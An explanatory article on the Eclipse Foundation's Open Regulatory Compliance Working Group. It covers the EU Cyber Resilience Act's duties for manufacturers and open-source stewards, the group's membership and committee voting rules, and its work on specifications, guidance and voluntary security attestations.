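# The Eclipse Foundation's Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group

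## The Cyber Resilience Act and why open-source foundations joined forces

The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group (ORC) is a membership body that helps the people who write, support and sell open-source software comply with new regulation. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit association in Brussels that provides a home for open-source projects, launched the group on 24 September 2024 and hosts it. The group works mainly on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of hardware and software. Since 2026 it has also worked on the EU's AI Act.

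Most of the group's work responds to a few articles of the CRA and to how commercial products are built. The law puts its main duties on the companies that sell the products, but the products consist largely of open-source code, and the companies often have no contract with the people who wrote it.

### What the law demands of manufacturers

The CRA, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), entered into force on 10 December 2024. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity and expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Examples include door cameras, password managers and operating systems. The regulation excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own security rules, and products made exclusively for defence.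 An online service is covered only if the product's maker built it, or had it built, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

The Act mainly regulates manufacturers, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. Under Article 13 and Annex I, manufacturers must assess the product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless the product will be used for less time. They must also keep a machine-readable list of the product's software components (a "software bill of materials"), write technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15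 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 also requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

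For manufacturers, only this reporting duty is in force so far. It began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on the market. Everything else in Article 13 starts on 11 December 2027.

### When open-source code falls outside, and who is a steward

Whether the CRA applies to open-source software depends on whether someone supplies it commercially. Under the recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, commercial supply includes charging a price, selling technical support for more than it costs, using the software as a platform to make money from other services, and taking donations that exceed costs with the intention of making a profit. A project does not become commercial because it publishes regular releases or receives money or code from companies that use it. A non-profit organisation that spends all its surplus on non-profit aims can develop open-source software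 without engaging in commercial activity. Individuals who contribute code to a project for which they are not responsible have no duties under the CRA.

That would leave organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of widely used projects, outside the law's scope. The legislators instead created a legal category, the open-source software steward. The European Union defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically gives sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, an FAQ from a German industry cooperative, lists Apache as very probably a steward.

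Article 24 requires much less of stewards than the Act requires of manufacturers. Stewards must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must cooperate with market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product rules) and give them the policy on a reasoned request. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the product, and severe incidents to the extent that these affect the systems they provide for its development.

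Stewards pay no administrative fines for breaking any of these rules, but the law as first published did not fully exempt them. Article 64(10) originally exempted them only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9. This left out paragraph 2, which sets the highest fines and covers failures to report, although the preamble described a complete exemption. In June 2025 the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) corrected the opening words of Article 64(10) to "paragraphs 2 to 9", and the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published the correction on 2 July.

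Sources disagree about when a steward's duties begin. TechTarget, a technology news site, counted stewards among those who had to report from 11 September 2026. The text of the law suggests a later date, because a steward's reporting duty comes from Article 24, and Article 71, which sets the dates, brings forward only Article 14 and the chapter on conformity assessment bodies. The *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, gives 11 December 2027 for stewards, as does *Art. 24 CRA*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman.

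### A library, a foundation and a router

Suppose a few volunteers write a small library (reusable code) that decodes network messages, and give it away. A foundation hosts the code, runs the servers that build it and helps steer its releases. A company compiles the library into a home router and sells the router under its own brand. Under the CRA, the volunteers have no obligations and the foundation is a steward. The company is a manufacturer and is responsible for the whole router, including the library.

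This is where due diligence comes in. Article 13(5) obliges the company to take care that components from third parties do not compromise the router's security, and it expressly includes open-source components that nobody ever supplied commercially. How much care depends on the risk. The preamble suggests four kinds of check:

- whether the component bears a CE marking
- whether it receives regular security updates
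- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

The CE check is useless for the volunteers' library because the volunteers are not manufacturers, and the preamble bars a steward from affixing the CE marking to software it supports. The company has to rely on the other checks. If it finds a flaw in the library, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the maintainers, repair its own product and share any fix it has written with them.

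Hundreds of manufacturers may ship the same open-source library, and each must do its own due diligence. The obvious people to ask are the volunteers who maintain the library and the foundation behind it. OpenSSF expects manufacturers to ask projects for information and help when they trace an exploited vulnerability to an open-source component. The volunteers have no legal duty to reply, but a company that gets no answer still has to satisfy the authorities, so it has good reason to keep asking.

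A security attestation could reduce some of this repetition, because many manufacturers could rely on the same one. It is a voluntary statement that open-source software meets all or some of the CRA's requirements. Developers, users or other third parties could carry out the assessment, and according to the preamble, manufacturers might start or pay for it. So the router company could fund an attestation of the library without asking the volunteers for money. But Article 25 only empowers the European Commission to set up attestation programmes. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a stocktake for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, reported in mid-September 2026 that no such mechanism existed yet.

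Harmonised standards matter to the company more directly. The Commission requests them from the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This is worth a good deal of money to a router manufacturer, because Annex III lists routers among the "important" products of class I. A company that applies the relevant harmonised standards in full may assess its own router. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside assessor unless it uses a European certification scheme or specifications adopted by the Commission. Whatever a standard includes about third-party components will therefore affect what the company wants from the library, even though the library's developers are not subject to the standard.

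According to Fermigier, the Official Journal had cited no harmonised standard for the CRA as of 13 September 2026. The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* listed the first batch for the third quarter of 2026 and more for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the law applies in full.

### The quarrel over the 2022 draft

The Commission proposed the CRA on 15 September 2022. According to the Wikipedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*, several free-software organisations objected that it would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development. Fermigier attributes the problem to the notion of "commercial activity", which determines whether the law applies. Read broadly, the phrase could have covered a foundation that gives software away but accepts sponsorship from companies. The foundation would then have had the same obligations as a router company, for code that volunteers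 wrote and with no product revenue to pay for the work. In an open letter of 17 April 2023, described in Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements*, members of the open-source community told the EU's legislators that the draft did not sufficiently consider the open-source ecosystem.

The final text met most of this. It ties commercial activity to making money from the software, and it gives foundations a separate role, that of steward, with light duties and no fines. In *OSS and the CRA*, Bursell (2025) attributes the separate treatment of open source to about two years of lobbying. Bursell co-chairs OpenSSF's policy group on the subject and so is hardly neutral, but the European Commission also describes the steward as a new legal category, introduced because unmonetised open-source software is so important for security.

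It is still not fully clear who counts as a steward. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July 2026. The law firm summary in Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it is not binding, but that authorities will probably follow it. Fermigier reads the guidance as exempting individual contributors and projects that make no money. An industry coalition had wanted an assurance that organisations giving only incidental support to a project are not stewards, but the Commission did not provide one, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

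### From seven foundations to a working group

By early 2024 the foundations had largely won the argument about their own liability. The European Parliament approved the Act on 12 March, and on 2 April seven foundations announced that they would work together on complying with it. They were the Apache Software Foundation, the Blender Foundation (3D graphics software), the OpenSSL Software Foundation (encryption), the foundations behind the programming languages PHP, Python and Rust, and the Eclipse Foundation.

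The joint text, the Eclipse Foundation's *The Open Source Community is Building Cybersecurity Processes for CRA Compliance*, gives fairly practical reasons for the foundations to volunteer even though they face no fines. The foundations estimate that more than 80% of the world's software infrastructure is open source. The CRA would lead to many European standards on secure software development, but the bodies that write such standards had little experience of open-source communities and no easy way to include them. Standards also take years to write, and the law would apply in 2027. If the foundations waited, others would define secure development for them, and their projects would face the resulting demands from manufacturers.

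The signatories started from the hypothesis that open-source communities' existing security documentation could serve as a starting point for the processes the law requires. Foundations had long-standing practices for peer review, releases and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the maintainers agree on when to make it public. The signatories admitted that these practices were often poorly aligned with one another and incompletely documented. The group therefore planned to begin by listing each foundation's existing policies and procedures, as van Gulik explained in *Open Source Community Unites to Build CRA-Compliant Cybersecurity Processes*, Apache's statement of the same day. It would then use them to develop common specifications for secure software development under the Eclipse Foundation's formal specification process. These specifications would be free to use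 and have a royalty-free patent licence. The signatories hoped that the results would inform the work of at least one European standards organisation.

In the CRA, "common specifications" are technical requirements that the Commission adopts when harmonised standards fail to appear, and products that follow them are presumed to conform. The foundations' specifications are easily confused with these but have no legal force of their own.

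The hypothesis was very plausible for stewards, because Article 24 mainly requires a documented security policy, and a foundation with a working disclosure process already has most of the content. It was much less obviously plausible for manufacturers, because a foundation's release procedure contains nothing about the risk assessment of a particular router or who will patch that router in its fifth year. Strictly, though, the hypothesis was only about a "useful starting point", which is a modest claim and hard to refute.

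The working group formally launched on 24 September 2024, a month before the CRA was signed. *The Eclipse Foundation Launches the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group* (Harris, 2024) set out a wider programme than the April text. Process specifications were still listed first, but the group would also work with the European institutions, take part in standardisation (it already had liaison status with CEN and CENELEC), run webinars with Commission staff and build a public collection of material explaining the CRA.

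The group of organisations involved had also changed. Harris named 26 participant organisations, including five of the April signatories (Apache, Blender, PHP, Python and Rust). Eclipse was the host, and OpenSSL was not on the list. The Eclipse Foundation's *Securing the Future of Open Source*, a blog post from the same day, added Ruby Central and presented Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, Nokia and Siemens as newly announced backers. These four companies make products, and Bosch said in its launch statement that it needed new processes for due diligence on open-source software, worked out between stewards and manufacturers.

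In *Welcome to the Initial Members of the Working Group!*, posted to the group's mailing list, Corbett greeted the first four formal members: Apache, Blender, Rust and CodeDay. CodeDay had backed the group at its launch but had not signed in April. The four big manufacturers had also backed the group, but none was among these first members.

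## Who belongs, who votes and whom the group speaks for

Manufacturers soon joined as strategic members, the most expensive class of membership. Nokia describes itself as a founding strategic member. Bosch became a strategic member in November 2024, according to *Welcome Bosch to the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group* (Corbett, 2024). Microsoft and Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, had followed by August 2025. The group had more than 50 members by then, according to *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group Welcomes New Members and Provides First Resources* (Harris, 2025). It has 63, including more than 20 open-source foundations, according to the Eclipse Foundation's 2026 annual report, which opens with Milinkovich's *A message from the Executive Director*.

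On the day Corbett welcomed Bosch, Daniel Thompson-Yvetot, who was thinking of getting involved, asked on the mailing list how many of the strategic members on the Steering Committee were not companies. Corbett replied with a pointer to the online member list and a table of how each class gets its seats, but did not give a number. Nokia, Bosch, Microsoft and Red Hat are all companies. How much that matters depends on what a strategic member can decide under the group's charter.

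### Who can join, and who pays

The latest known version of the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group Charter* is 1.1, from January 2025. It provides for five classes of member and two governing committees, the Steering Committee and the Specification Committee.

| Class | Who can join | Annual fee | Seats on each committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Organisations that invest significant resources in the group | €10,000 to €50,000 | One per member |
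| Participant | Typically organisations with related products or services | €0 to €20,000 | One for the whole class |
| Foundation | Recognised non-profits that host open-source projects | None | At least three for the whole class |
| Committer | Individuals with the right to change the group's own projects | None | None |
| Guest | Universities, research centres and similar bodies | None | None |

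A strategic member pays €50,000 a year if its revenue exceeds €1 billion, €35,000 if it exceeds €100 million, €20,000 if it exceeds €50 million and €10,000 otherwise. Participants in the same four revenue tiers pay €20,000, €10,000, €5,000 and nothing. Strategic and participant members must also belong to the Eclipse Foundation and pay its separate dues. Nobody paid a fee to the working group in 2024.

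For a company the size of Bosch, a guaranteed seat on both committees costs €30,000 a year more than a vote for the participants' representative. At the listed rates, the four strategic members together pay €200,000 a year. That is small compared with the Eclipse Foundation's total revenue of €15.4 million in 2025, but it is probably much of the group's fee income, since the foundations, guests and smallest participants pay nothing. Sponsors can contribute money without becoming members.

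Free membership for foundations also suits the companies that pay. Walli (2024), who represented Microsoft on the Eclipse Foundation's board, explained why in *Current Working Group Charter and the Foundations Class of Members*. Microsoft depends heavily on the foundations' software and needs them to cope with the CRA. Walli hoped that all of them would join, so that the group's work would reflect as broad a consensus as possible. Specifications from four large companies would carry much less weight in Brussels than ones that Apache and 20 other foundations had helped to write. Walli also argued that Eclipse's rules on patents, competition law and specifications should give regulators confidence in the results.

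Government officials can take part without joining. The charter provides for a Public Sector Engagement Forum, where officials are "observers" and have no vote. The group briefs them and asks whether its specifications fit the laws they are meant to address.

### The arithmetic of the Steering Committee

The Steering Committee sets the group's strategy, budget, fees and plan of specifications. Each strategic member appoints one representative, and the participants together elect one. The foundations elect three, plus one more for every five strategic seats beyond the first, so they would gain a fourth seat when a sixth strategic member joined. In January 2026, Fazli's *Reminder* called for nominations for three foundation seats. If Eclipse applied the formula, the group had at most five strategic members then.

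With four strategic members, the full committee has 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 seats. Most decisions need a simple majority of the representatives at the meeting, which is five votes if all eight attend. Adopting a specification, amending the charter, renaming the group and changing what members pay all need two-thirds, or six of eight votes. To amend the charter, the four companies would have to win over two other representatives, and the three foundations could block the amendment by voting together.

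Because the rule counts only the representatives at the meeting, an empty foundation seat makes a difference:

| Foundation seats filled | Representatives | Votes needed to amend the charter | Can the four companies amend it alone? | Can the foundations block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | No | No |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes | No |

So the foundations lose their veto if one of their seats is vacant, and the four companies can then win any ordinary vote by four to three. If a fifth strategic member joins, the foundations have no veto even with all their seats filled, because the other six representatives are exactly two-thirds of the nine.

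The group's first election, in November 2024, left one of the three foundation seats on the Steering Committee empty (Fazli, 2024, *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group - Announcing Committee Representatives*). In January 2026 Roberto Di Cosmo of Software Heritage, an archive of source code, gave up another. *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group - Announcing Candidates* (Fazli, 2026) listed Apache's Dirk-Willem van Gulik as the only foundation representative on the committee and the other two seats as vacant. If the group had four strategic members, those companies could have amended the charter without anyone else's support for about six weeks. Then OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, offered to fill one of the seats. The Steering Committee raised no objection, and Olle E. Johansson will represent OWASP until the next annual election (*OWASP joins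 ORC Steering Committee*, 2026). The foundations did not vote as a class on the appointment.

The foundations were free to stand for election. Eclipse invited nominations, including self-nominations, but only one person stood for three seats, although the group had around 20 foundation members. Every candidate in both elections was elected unopposed. Perhaps the foundations, which tend to have few staff to spare, care more about the Specification Committee, where they filled all three of their seats both times.

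That committee has one more seat, for the committee that manages the group's projects. With four strategic members, there are nine seats, and a specification needs six votes. The four companies can block a specification but cannot adopt one alone, and the three foundations need at least one ally to block anything.

These calculations assume full attendance, no extra representatives and four companies that vote as a bloc. Eclipse's executive director may appoint additional people to either committee and must also approve the charter. Corbett told the members about the approval requirement in *Charter Review Period Clarification and Next Steps*, when the charter was still a draft. According to the notice of version 1.1, both the director and the committee approved that amendment. The director's powers are a real obstacle to a takeover by the strategic members, but the director is not wholly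 independent of them, because Bosch, Microsoft and Red Hat are also strategic members of the Eclipse Foundation as a whole.

The companies do not obviously want the same things either. Nokia and Bosch make devices, while Microsoft expects that it may count as a steward for some of the projects it started. Companies and foundations also overlap. Brian Fox, one of Apache's representatives, is chief technology officer of the software company Sonatype. He said so in the *Reminder* thread (2026) when standing for the Specification Committee, and he has also contributed to Apache for nearly two decades. The number of corporate seats is therefore only a rough guide to how anyone will vote, and no contested decision appears in the election notices.

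### Developers without a vote

The first approved charter had no place for individual developers. Scott Lewis, who leads an Eclipse project and had been a committer (a developer with the right to change a project's code) for more than 20 years, complained about this in *ORC Charter*, a mailing-list post of 13 December 2024. Lewis argued that individual developers would do much of the security work. Lewis also objected on legal grounds, believing that the CRA recognised "project-level stewards", but the law requires a steward to be a legal person, so an individual maintainer cannot be one.

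Langel (2024), the group's senior technical lead, answered that the omission was an accident and that a correction was under way. In early January Lewis asked again, because a call the following Monday seemed to be for members only. Langel replied the same day that the Steering Committee had approved the change, and promised some flexibility in the meantime about who could join calls (continuation of the thread, 2025). The amendment came four weeks after the complaint, which is quick for a body that has to meet only twice a year.

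The amendment gave committers free membership, but no seat on either committee and no vote in committee elections. The class covers only people who can commit code to the Eclipse projects "included in the scope of this Working Group", and the group's own projects write specifications. Read literally, the definition admits a developer who helps to draft the group's documents but not one who has maintained an unrelated Eclipse project for 20 years, unless the Steering Committee brings that project into scope or the developer's employer is a member. Volunteers whose library is used in a router would not qualify as committers, and they could not join as a foundation without a registered non-profit.

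Some organised projects had the same difficulty. In June 2024 Joe Murray, writing for the open-source project CiviCRM, objected that the draft charter excluded CiviCRM by admitting only organisations with recognised non-profit status in their country of registration. In *Changing the name of “Steward” member class to “Foundation” member*, Murray (2024) also thanked Eclipse for offering to look into a donation that would cover the cost of an ordinary membership. Version 1.1 of the charter still contains the wording Murray objected to.

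Eclipse renamed the class, which was originally called "Steward". Langel explained that a company can also be a steward, and that one organisation can be the manufacturer of one project and the steward of another. The original name would have suggested that all members of the class were stewards under the CRA and that no one else was.

### "One voice in Brussels"

On the day the group launched, van Gulik wrote in *Formation of the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group* that it would "help the open source ecosystem prepare itself" for regulation. Later statements make larger claims. Slides by Eclipse's Carneiro (2025), *Tackling the Cyber Resilience Act through Open Collaboration*, list "representativity" as one of the group's four pillars and describe it as uniting global enterprises, smaller firms, researchers and foundations. Gaël Blondelle, Eclipse's chief membership officer, told Electronic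 Specifier in *Eclipse Foundation bridges open source and regulation* that the group's focus was supporting "the entire open source community".

Mike Linksvayer, GitHub's head of developer policy, credited Eclipse with getting the open-source community "to speak with one voice in Brussels". He said this in the press release announcing that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had joined the group, so the praise came from within the group.

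Several people have suggested that others could copy the arrangement. Walli expected it to set the pattern for other EU regulation. Milinkovich writes that the group has shown how open-source communities can work constructively with policymakers and industry. The annual report uses the word "model", but for all 20 of Eclipse's industry collaborations, most of which build software together and have little to do with regulation.

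The group has good grounds for claiming to represent open-source foundations and the large companies that use their code. More than 20 foundations have joined, at no cost, and they have elected representatives on both committees. Its claim to speak for the entire community is weaker. Suppose the members had to agree on how much security information a manufacturer may expect from a small project. Each manufacturer with strategic membership would automatically have a vote. Foundations would have a few votes and would probably defend the projects they host, but many projects have no foundation, and their maintainers would have no vote. The companies might still agree to something reasonable because they depend on the maintainers' goodwill, but the voting rules would not require them to.

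Maintainers without a vote can still take part in the discussion. Anyone with an Eclipse account can join the mailing list, which had 193 subscribers according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Mailing list* page, and anyone can read its archive. The group drafts its documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, which *Welcome to the new members* (Rico and Giacomoni, 2026) calls "the place where work is happening". Access to calls seems to have widened since Lewis's complaint. In March 2026, Rico posted minutes on GitHub from a special interest group's call and invited everyone on the mailing list to a meeting about the Commission's draft guidance (*Minutes from the SIG meeting + CRA Draft guidance meeting*).

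The two committees work less openly. At the start, the Eclipse Foundation promised in *ORC Working Group News and Updates* (2024) to share the minutes of the first Steering Committee meeting on the list. But Langel (2025) explained in *ORC WG key stakeholder coordination* that the weekly notices usually leave out committee meetings because they "are not public". Jeremy Stanley, who represents the foundations on the Specification Committee, had assumed otherwise. Stanley (2025) pointed out that committee members typically report on their meetings during the cyber resilience group's calls, so people outside the committees usually hear about decisions after the vote.

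## The specifications, guidance and attestation work

The group has published a good deal of guidance since 2024, but apparently none of it needed the Specification Committee's two-thirds vote. The FAQ, the inventory and the white papers went through a looser procedure. The group's only formal specification was still unfinished in spring 2026.

### How a question becomes a document

A document usually starts when someone asks a question on the mailing list or opens an issue on GitHub. Early on, members kept discussing the same questions on the list without settling them. They hoped GitHub would help, since an issue there stays open until someone closes it.

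Larger subjects go to a task force, a few volunteers who hold regular public calls. In spring 2025 the group's co-chairs, Perala and van Gulik, announced a task force for every project in the "deliverables plan", the list of documents the group meant to write. Each task force drafts its document on GitHub, where anyone can propose wording changes, and then calls for a general review.

The inventory of resources reached its first version in about three months. In February 2025 Langel was looking for people to work on it at a workshop in Brussels, according to the mailing-list archive of the Eclipse Foundation (2025). The special interest group (SIG) on cyber resilience approved version 1.0 on 12 May, and the ORC Working Group (2025) presents it as the members' consensus. The text was still open to changes after approval, since Harris announced in August that the inventory was ready for community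 review.

The inventory lists existing specifications, best practices and reference material under headings such as vulnerability management, due diligence and similar legislation. Its drafters used large language models and published their prompts in an annex. The inventory resembles the first step of the foundations' April 2024 plan, which was to list their existing policies. Maintainers can use it to find material, but not to determine which practices would satisfy an authority.

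A specification takes more work. Someone has to propose an Eclipse specification project, the proposal goes through a review of at least a week, and the project adopts a patent licence before the committee votes on any text. The licence matters because a company that builds its processes around a specification wants to know that other contributors won't later sue it over patents, a concern that doesn't arise with a FAQ.

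| Output | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability handling specification | In development, no release (spring 2026) |
| CRA FAQ | Online, with some answers still drafts (2025) |
| Inventory of resources | Version 1.0 (May 2025) |
| Stewards white paper | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
| Due diligence white paper | Draft (around August 2026) |
| Attestation proposal | No release (March 2026) |

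### The unfinished specification

In *Cyber Resilience Practices Creation Review*, Langel (2024) proposed a project to write the group's specifications. The project had no initial text, and its schedule depended on coordination with "the institutions". Its creation review took place on 4 December 2024, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Practices* page.

The ORC Working Group's first specification, the *Vulnerability Handling Specification*, sets out what a project's vulnerability policy should contain: how to receive reports, fix and disclose the problem, and deal with vulnerable dependencies (other people's code on which the project relies). With such a policy, a researcher who found a flaw in the router company's library would know where to report it, and the maintainers would know what to do if the flaw was in a package the library uses. This is the closest the group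 has come to the specifications for secure software development promised in April 2024, although it covers only one part of the subject.

The Eclipse Foundation's project dashboards are a poor guide to activity. One, *Eclipse Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group*, makes the specification project look abandoned, with three commits (saved changes) in 12 months, all by one person within about two minutes on 22 September 2025. Another, *Cyber Resilience Attestations*, reports "no activity" for the attestation project, whose repository had 86 commits by March 2026. The specification's own repository had 15 commits by then, which is still very few, and no release. In April 2026 the Eclipse Foundation still listed the specification project as "incubating". The committee had evidently not adopted the specification by then, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

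The specification's intended audience is unclear. The repository describes it as guidance for "open source codebases" that should work under any country's law, while the Eclipse project page describes it as covering products with digital elements and the CRA's essential requirements. It would be hard to write one text for both, because a router manufacturer normally has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and the volunteers behind a library used in the router have no such duty.

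Manufacturers will also have an alternative. CEN-CENELEC (2025) presented a draft European standard on vulnerability handling, with assessment criteria designed to support a presumption of conformity. The group's specification can't offer that presumption, which may be one reason the work has gone slowly.

### One answer from the FAQ

The CRA FAQ covers narrower questions, such as whether a project must notify ENISA of every vulnerability within 24 hours, or how the CRA treats deliberately vulnerable training software. The ORC Working Group (2025) has a task force to maintain the FAQ. The group also promoted the FAQ in a 2025 webinar with GitHub, which drew more than 200 live viewers.

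The CRA may not apply to the library's maintainer, even if the maintainer accepts donations. According to the ORC Working Group's *CRA FAQ* (2025), individuals are outside the CRA's scope if they make no money from the project, or if they make money without intending a profit. In the second case, the maintainer must pass the preamble's tests on platforms and on income above costs, and must not require users to hand over personal data except to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

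A maintainer whose only income is €3,000 a year in donations, and who spends €4,000 on servers and testing, is outside the law's scope, but one who takes no donations and makes users agree to advertising based on their data is within it. This is a sensible reading of the law's preamble, and much easier to follow than the preamble itself.

For organisations, however, the same answer contained only a promise of more information once the Commission had clarified matters. The page also carried a warning that the task force had not reviewed the answer and that it might be incomplete or incorrect. That's awkward, because most maintainers first want to know whether the law applies at all.

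Guidance also goes out of date. In a recap of the webinar, the Eclipse Foundation told maintainers that they face no fines unless they are manufacturers or stewards. The July 2025 correction to the CRA exempted stewards from all administrative fines, so the recap now wrongly implies that stewards can be fined.

### What stewards do and what manufacturers should check

Work on the stewards white paper began with an empty file and a search for every article of the CRA that mentions stewards. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes a basic mismatch between the law and practice that came up in the discussions. The law assumes that a steward imposes a security policy on a project, but many projects write their own, and the steward supplies coordination and infrastructure. A foundation with hundreds of projects could therefore have to answer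 to an authority for policies it did not write. It could perhaps adopt a short common policy and leave the details to each project, if the authorities accepted that.

In a post on 18 November 2025, Rybczynska asked for comments by 20 November. The ORC Working Group (2025) also called for comments on the mailing list.

Version 1.0 ran to 25 pages, according to heise online, a German technology news site. It applies only to projects that have a steward, and most have none. It does not help an organisation work out whether it is a steward. The group left that to the FAQ, where it was waiting for the Commission before answering the question of scope.

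Version 2.0, which Mikael Barbero prepared, is more useful on reporting. Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper* lists three tiers of duties, depending on whether a steward provides non-technical support, IT infrastructure or engineering. The tiers follow from the wording of Article 24. A foundation that only looks after a project's money and trademarks presumably has nothing to report. If it runs the project's build servers, it must report severe incidents that affect them, and if its engineers work on the code, it must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The new version has eight worked scenarios and treats stewardship project by project, so an organisation can be a steward for some of its projects and not for others. Barbero worked from the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026. The final guidance came out in July, so the white paper needs checking against it.

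The white paper on due diligence is for manufacturers. It grew out of a workshop on 29 January 2026 that a team from Nokia prepared. Timo Perala then moved the discussion to the vulnerability handling task force's fortnightly calls (*Continuing Due Diligence work*, 2026). By around August, the participants had agreed to limit the paper to Article 13(5), separate legal duties from good practice, and keep the effort proportionate to the risk. Rico reports in *Minutes from the Due diligence meeting today* that they also want manufacturers to look at how a project is run, including how quickly it responds to proposed security fixes and whether it has a plan for replacing its maintainers.

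Asking about succession is useful because the router company has to support its product for years, while the checks in the CRA's preamble mostly concern a component's present condition, such as whether it gets regular updates. If the library's only maintainer quits in the second year, the company will have to fix the code itself or replace it. But a project with one maintainer will nearly always fail a check on succession, however good its code. The company could respond by paying for a second maintainer or by dropping the library.

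The paper was still a draft at that stage. *CRA Due Diligence* (Loungou, 2026) covered the same subject in the Eclipse newsletter on 29 October.

### Who would attest, and who would pay

The group has put much more visible effort into security attestations, the voluntary statements that Article 25 allows. In September 2025, *Cyber Resilience Attestations* (Black, 2025) proposed an Eclipse project that would run parallel to the working group and recommend what attestations should contain and how to issue and authenticate them. Interested parties included Apache, GitHub, Red Hat and the Rust Foundation. By March 2026, the ORC Working Group's *cra-attestations* repository listed 25 contributors and a target of a "mature proposal" by the second quarter of the year. Anyone can attend the meetings, including people who don't belong to Eclipse.

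Black wanted stewards to be able to write attestations, in addition to the developers, users and third parties named in Article 25, but a steward often knows little about individual packages. At a meeting in March 2026, Salve J. Nilsen of CPANSec, a security group for the Perl language's package archive, pointed out that the archive could not attest to all its packages, because only each package's maintainers could do that. The minutes of the ORC Working Group (2026) also record a comment that an independent laboratory's attestation seems more reliable than a manufacturer's own statement, but that this does not hold for open source. That would favour attestations by maintainers because they know the code best, although they also have the least time to write them.

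A manufacturer could use an attestation as evidence in its own risk assessment, but would remain responsible for the whole product. The work saved would depend on the library's dependencies. If the library uses 40 other packages and only five have attestations, the manufacturer still has 35 to investigate. One participant in the March meeting therefore thought it more valuable to cover complete dependency chains than to collect scattered attestations.

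Supporters hope that manufacturers will pay for this saving. A talk at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels, raised the possibility that projects could earn lasting income without changing their licence or charging for use (FOSDEM's *Could Compliance Costs Sustain FOSS?*). One proposal on the group's mailing list in 2024 was "donation for attestation", in which a company's donation would pay for the security work and the project would issue a new attestation with each major release.

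Mattijsen raised a problem with this on the mailing list. Suppose 300 manufacturers use the library and share the €30,000 annual cost of a thorough attestation. Each pays €100, far less than a separate investigation would cost. But if the attestation is public, a company that pays nothing can use it too. The maintainers could instead issue it only to paying companies, which could not pass it on to their customers. That would protect the income, but everyone else would go back to sending questionnaires. Mattijsen feared that attestations anyone could pass on would ruin any business plan for stewards, especially in smaller communities.

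The group's joint statement of April 2026 did not resolve this. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) sets out a scheme with several levels of attestation, free basic documents as the default, and direct payments from manufacturers to projects. It does not specify what the higher levels would cost, who could see them or how the money would be collected. The omission was deliberate. At the March meeting, one participant noted that the draft lacked a funding mechanism, and Black suggested keeping the remarks on funding general to avoid a long argument over details.

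The statement also calls for a scheme that puts no indirect pressure on very small projects. That will be difficult, because the statement itself argues that attestations make a project more attractive to manufacturers. If they do, projects without them become less attractive, even though attestations are voluntary.

Rico sent the finished text to the mailing list a week before publication, in the thread *Joint statement on the value of voluntary security attestations*, and asked for any strong concerns. The next day Giacomoni invited supporters to send short quotes for publicity. Apart from Giacomoni, nine people replied between 10 and 17 April, according to the list archive of the Eclipse Foundation (2026). In the same thread, Benito Bethencourt (2026) sent a quote on behalf of the Software Transparency Foundation, praising attestations as a scalable link between industry and projects of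 every size. Because the thread was a call for endorsements, it is a poor measure of disagreement, and the most detailed objections came from outside it.

### The case against attestations

In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, Neag, OpenSSF's EU policy adviser, had already argued by January 2026 against attestations from projects and stewards. Neag mainly worries that a voluntary statement will soon become a promise that companies cite in contracts and audits, shifting responsibility back to the people whom the CRA deliberately left alone. Neag points to a US government form for software vendors. When people later suggested using it for open-source projects, open-source communities almost universally rejected it. Neag also thinks that payment would divide projects into "certified", well-funded ones and "unreliable" ones, whatever the quality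 of their code.

The joint statement partly meets the objection about money, since the basic documents would be free and payments would not depend on joining a foundation. Neag also argues that an attestation describes the code at one moment and will probably be out of date by the time a manufacturer builds that code into a product. The statement has no good answer to this, and a scheme tied to major releases would have the same weakness.

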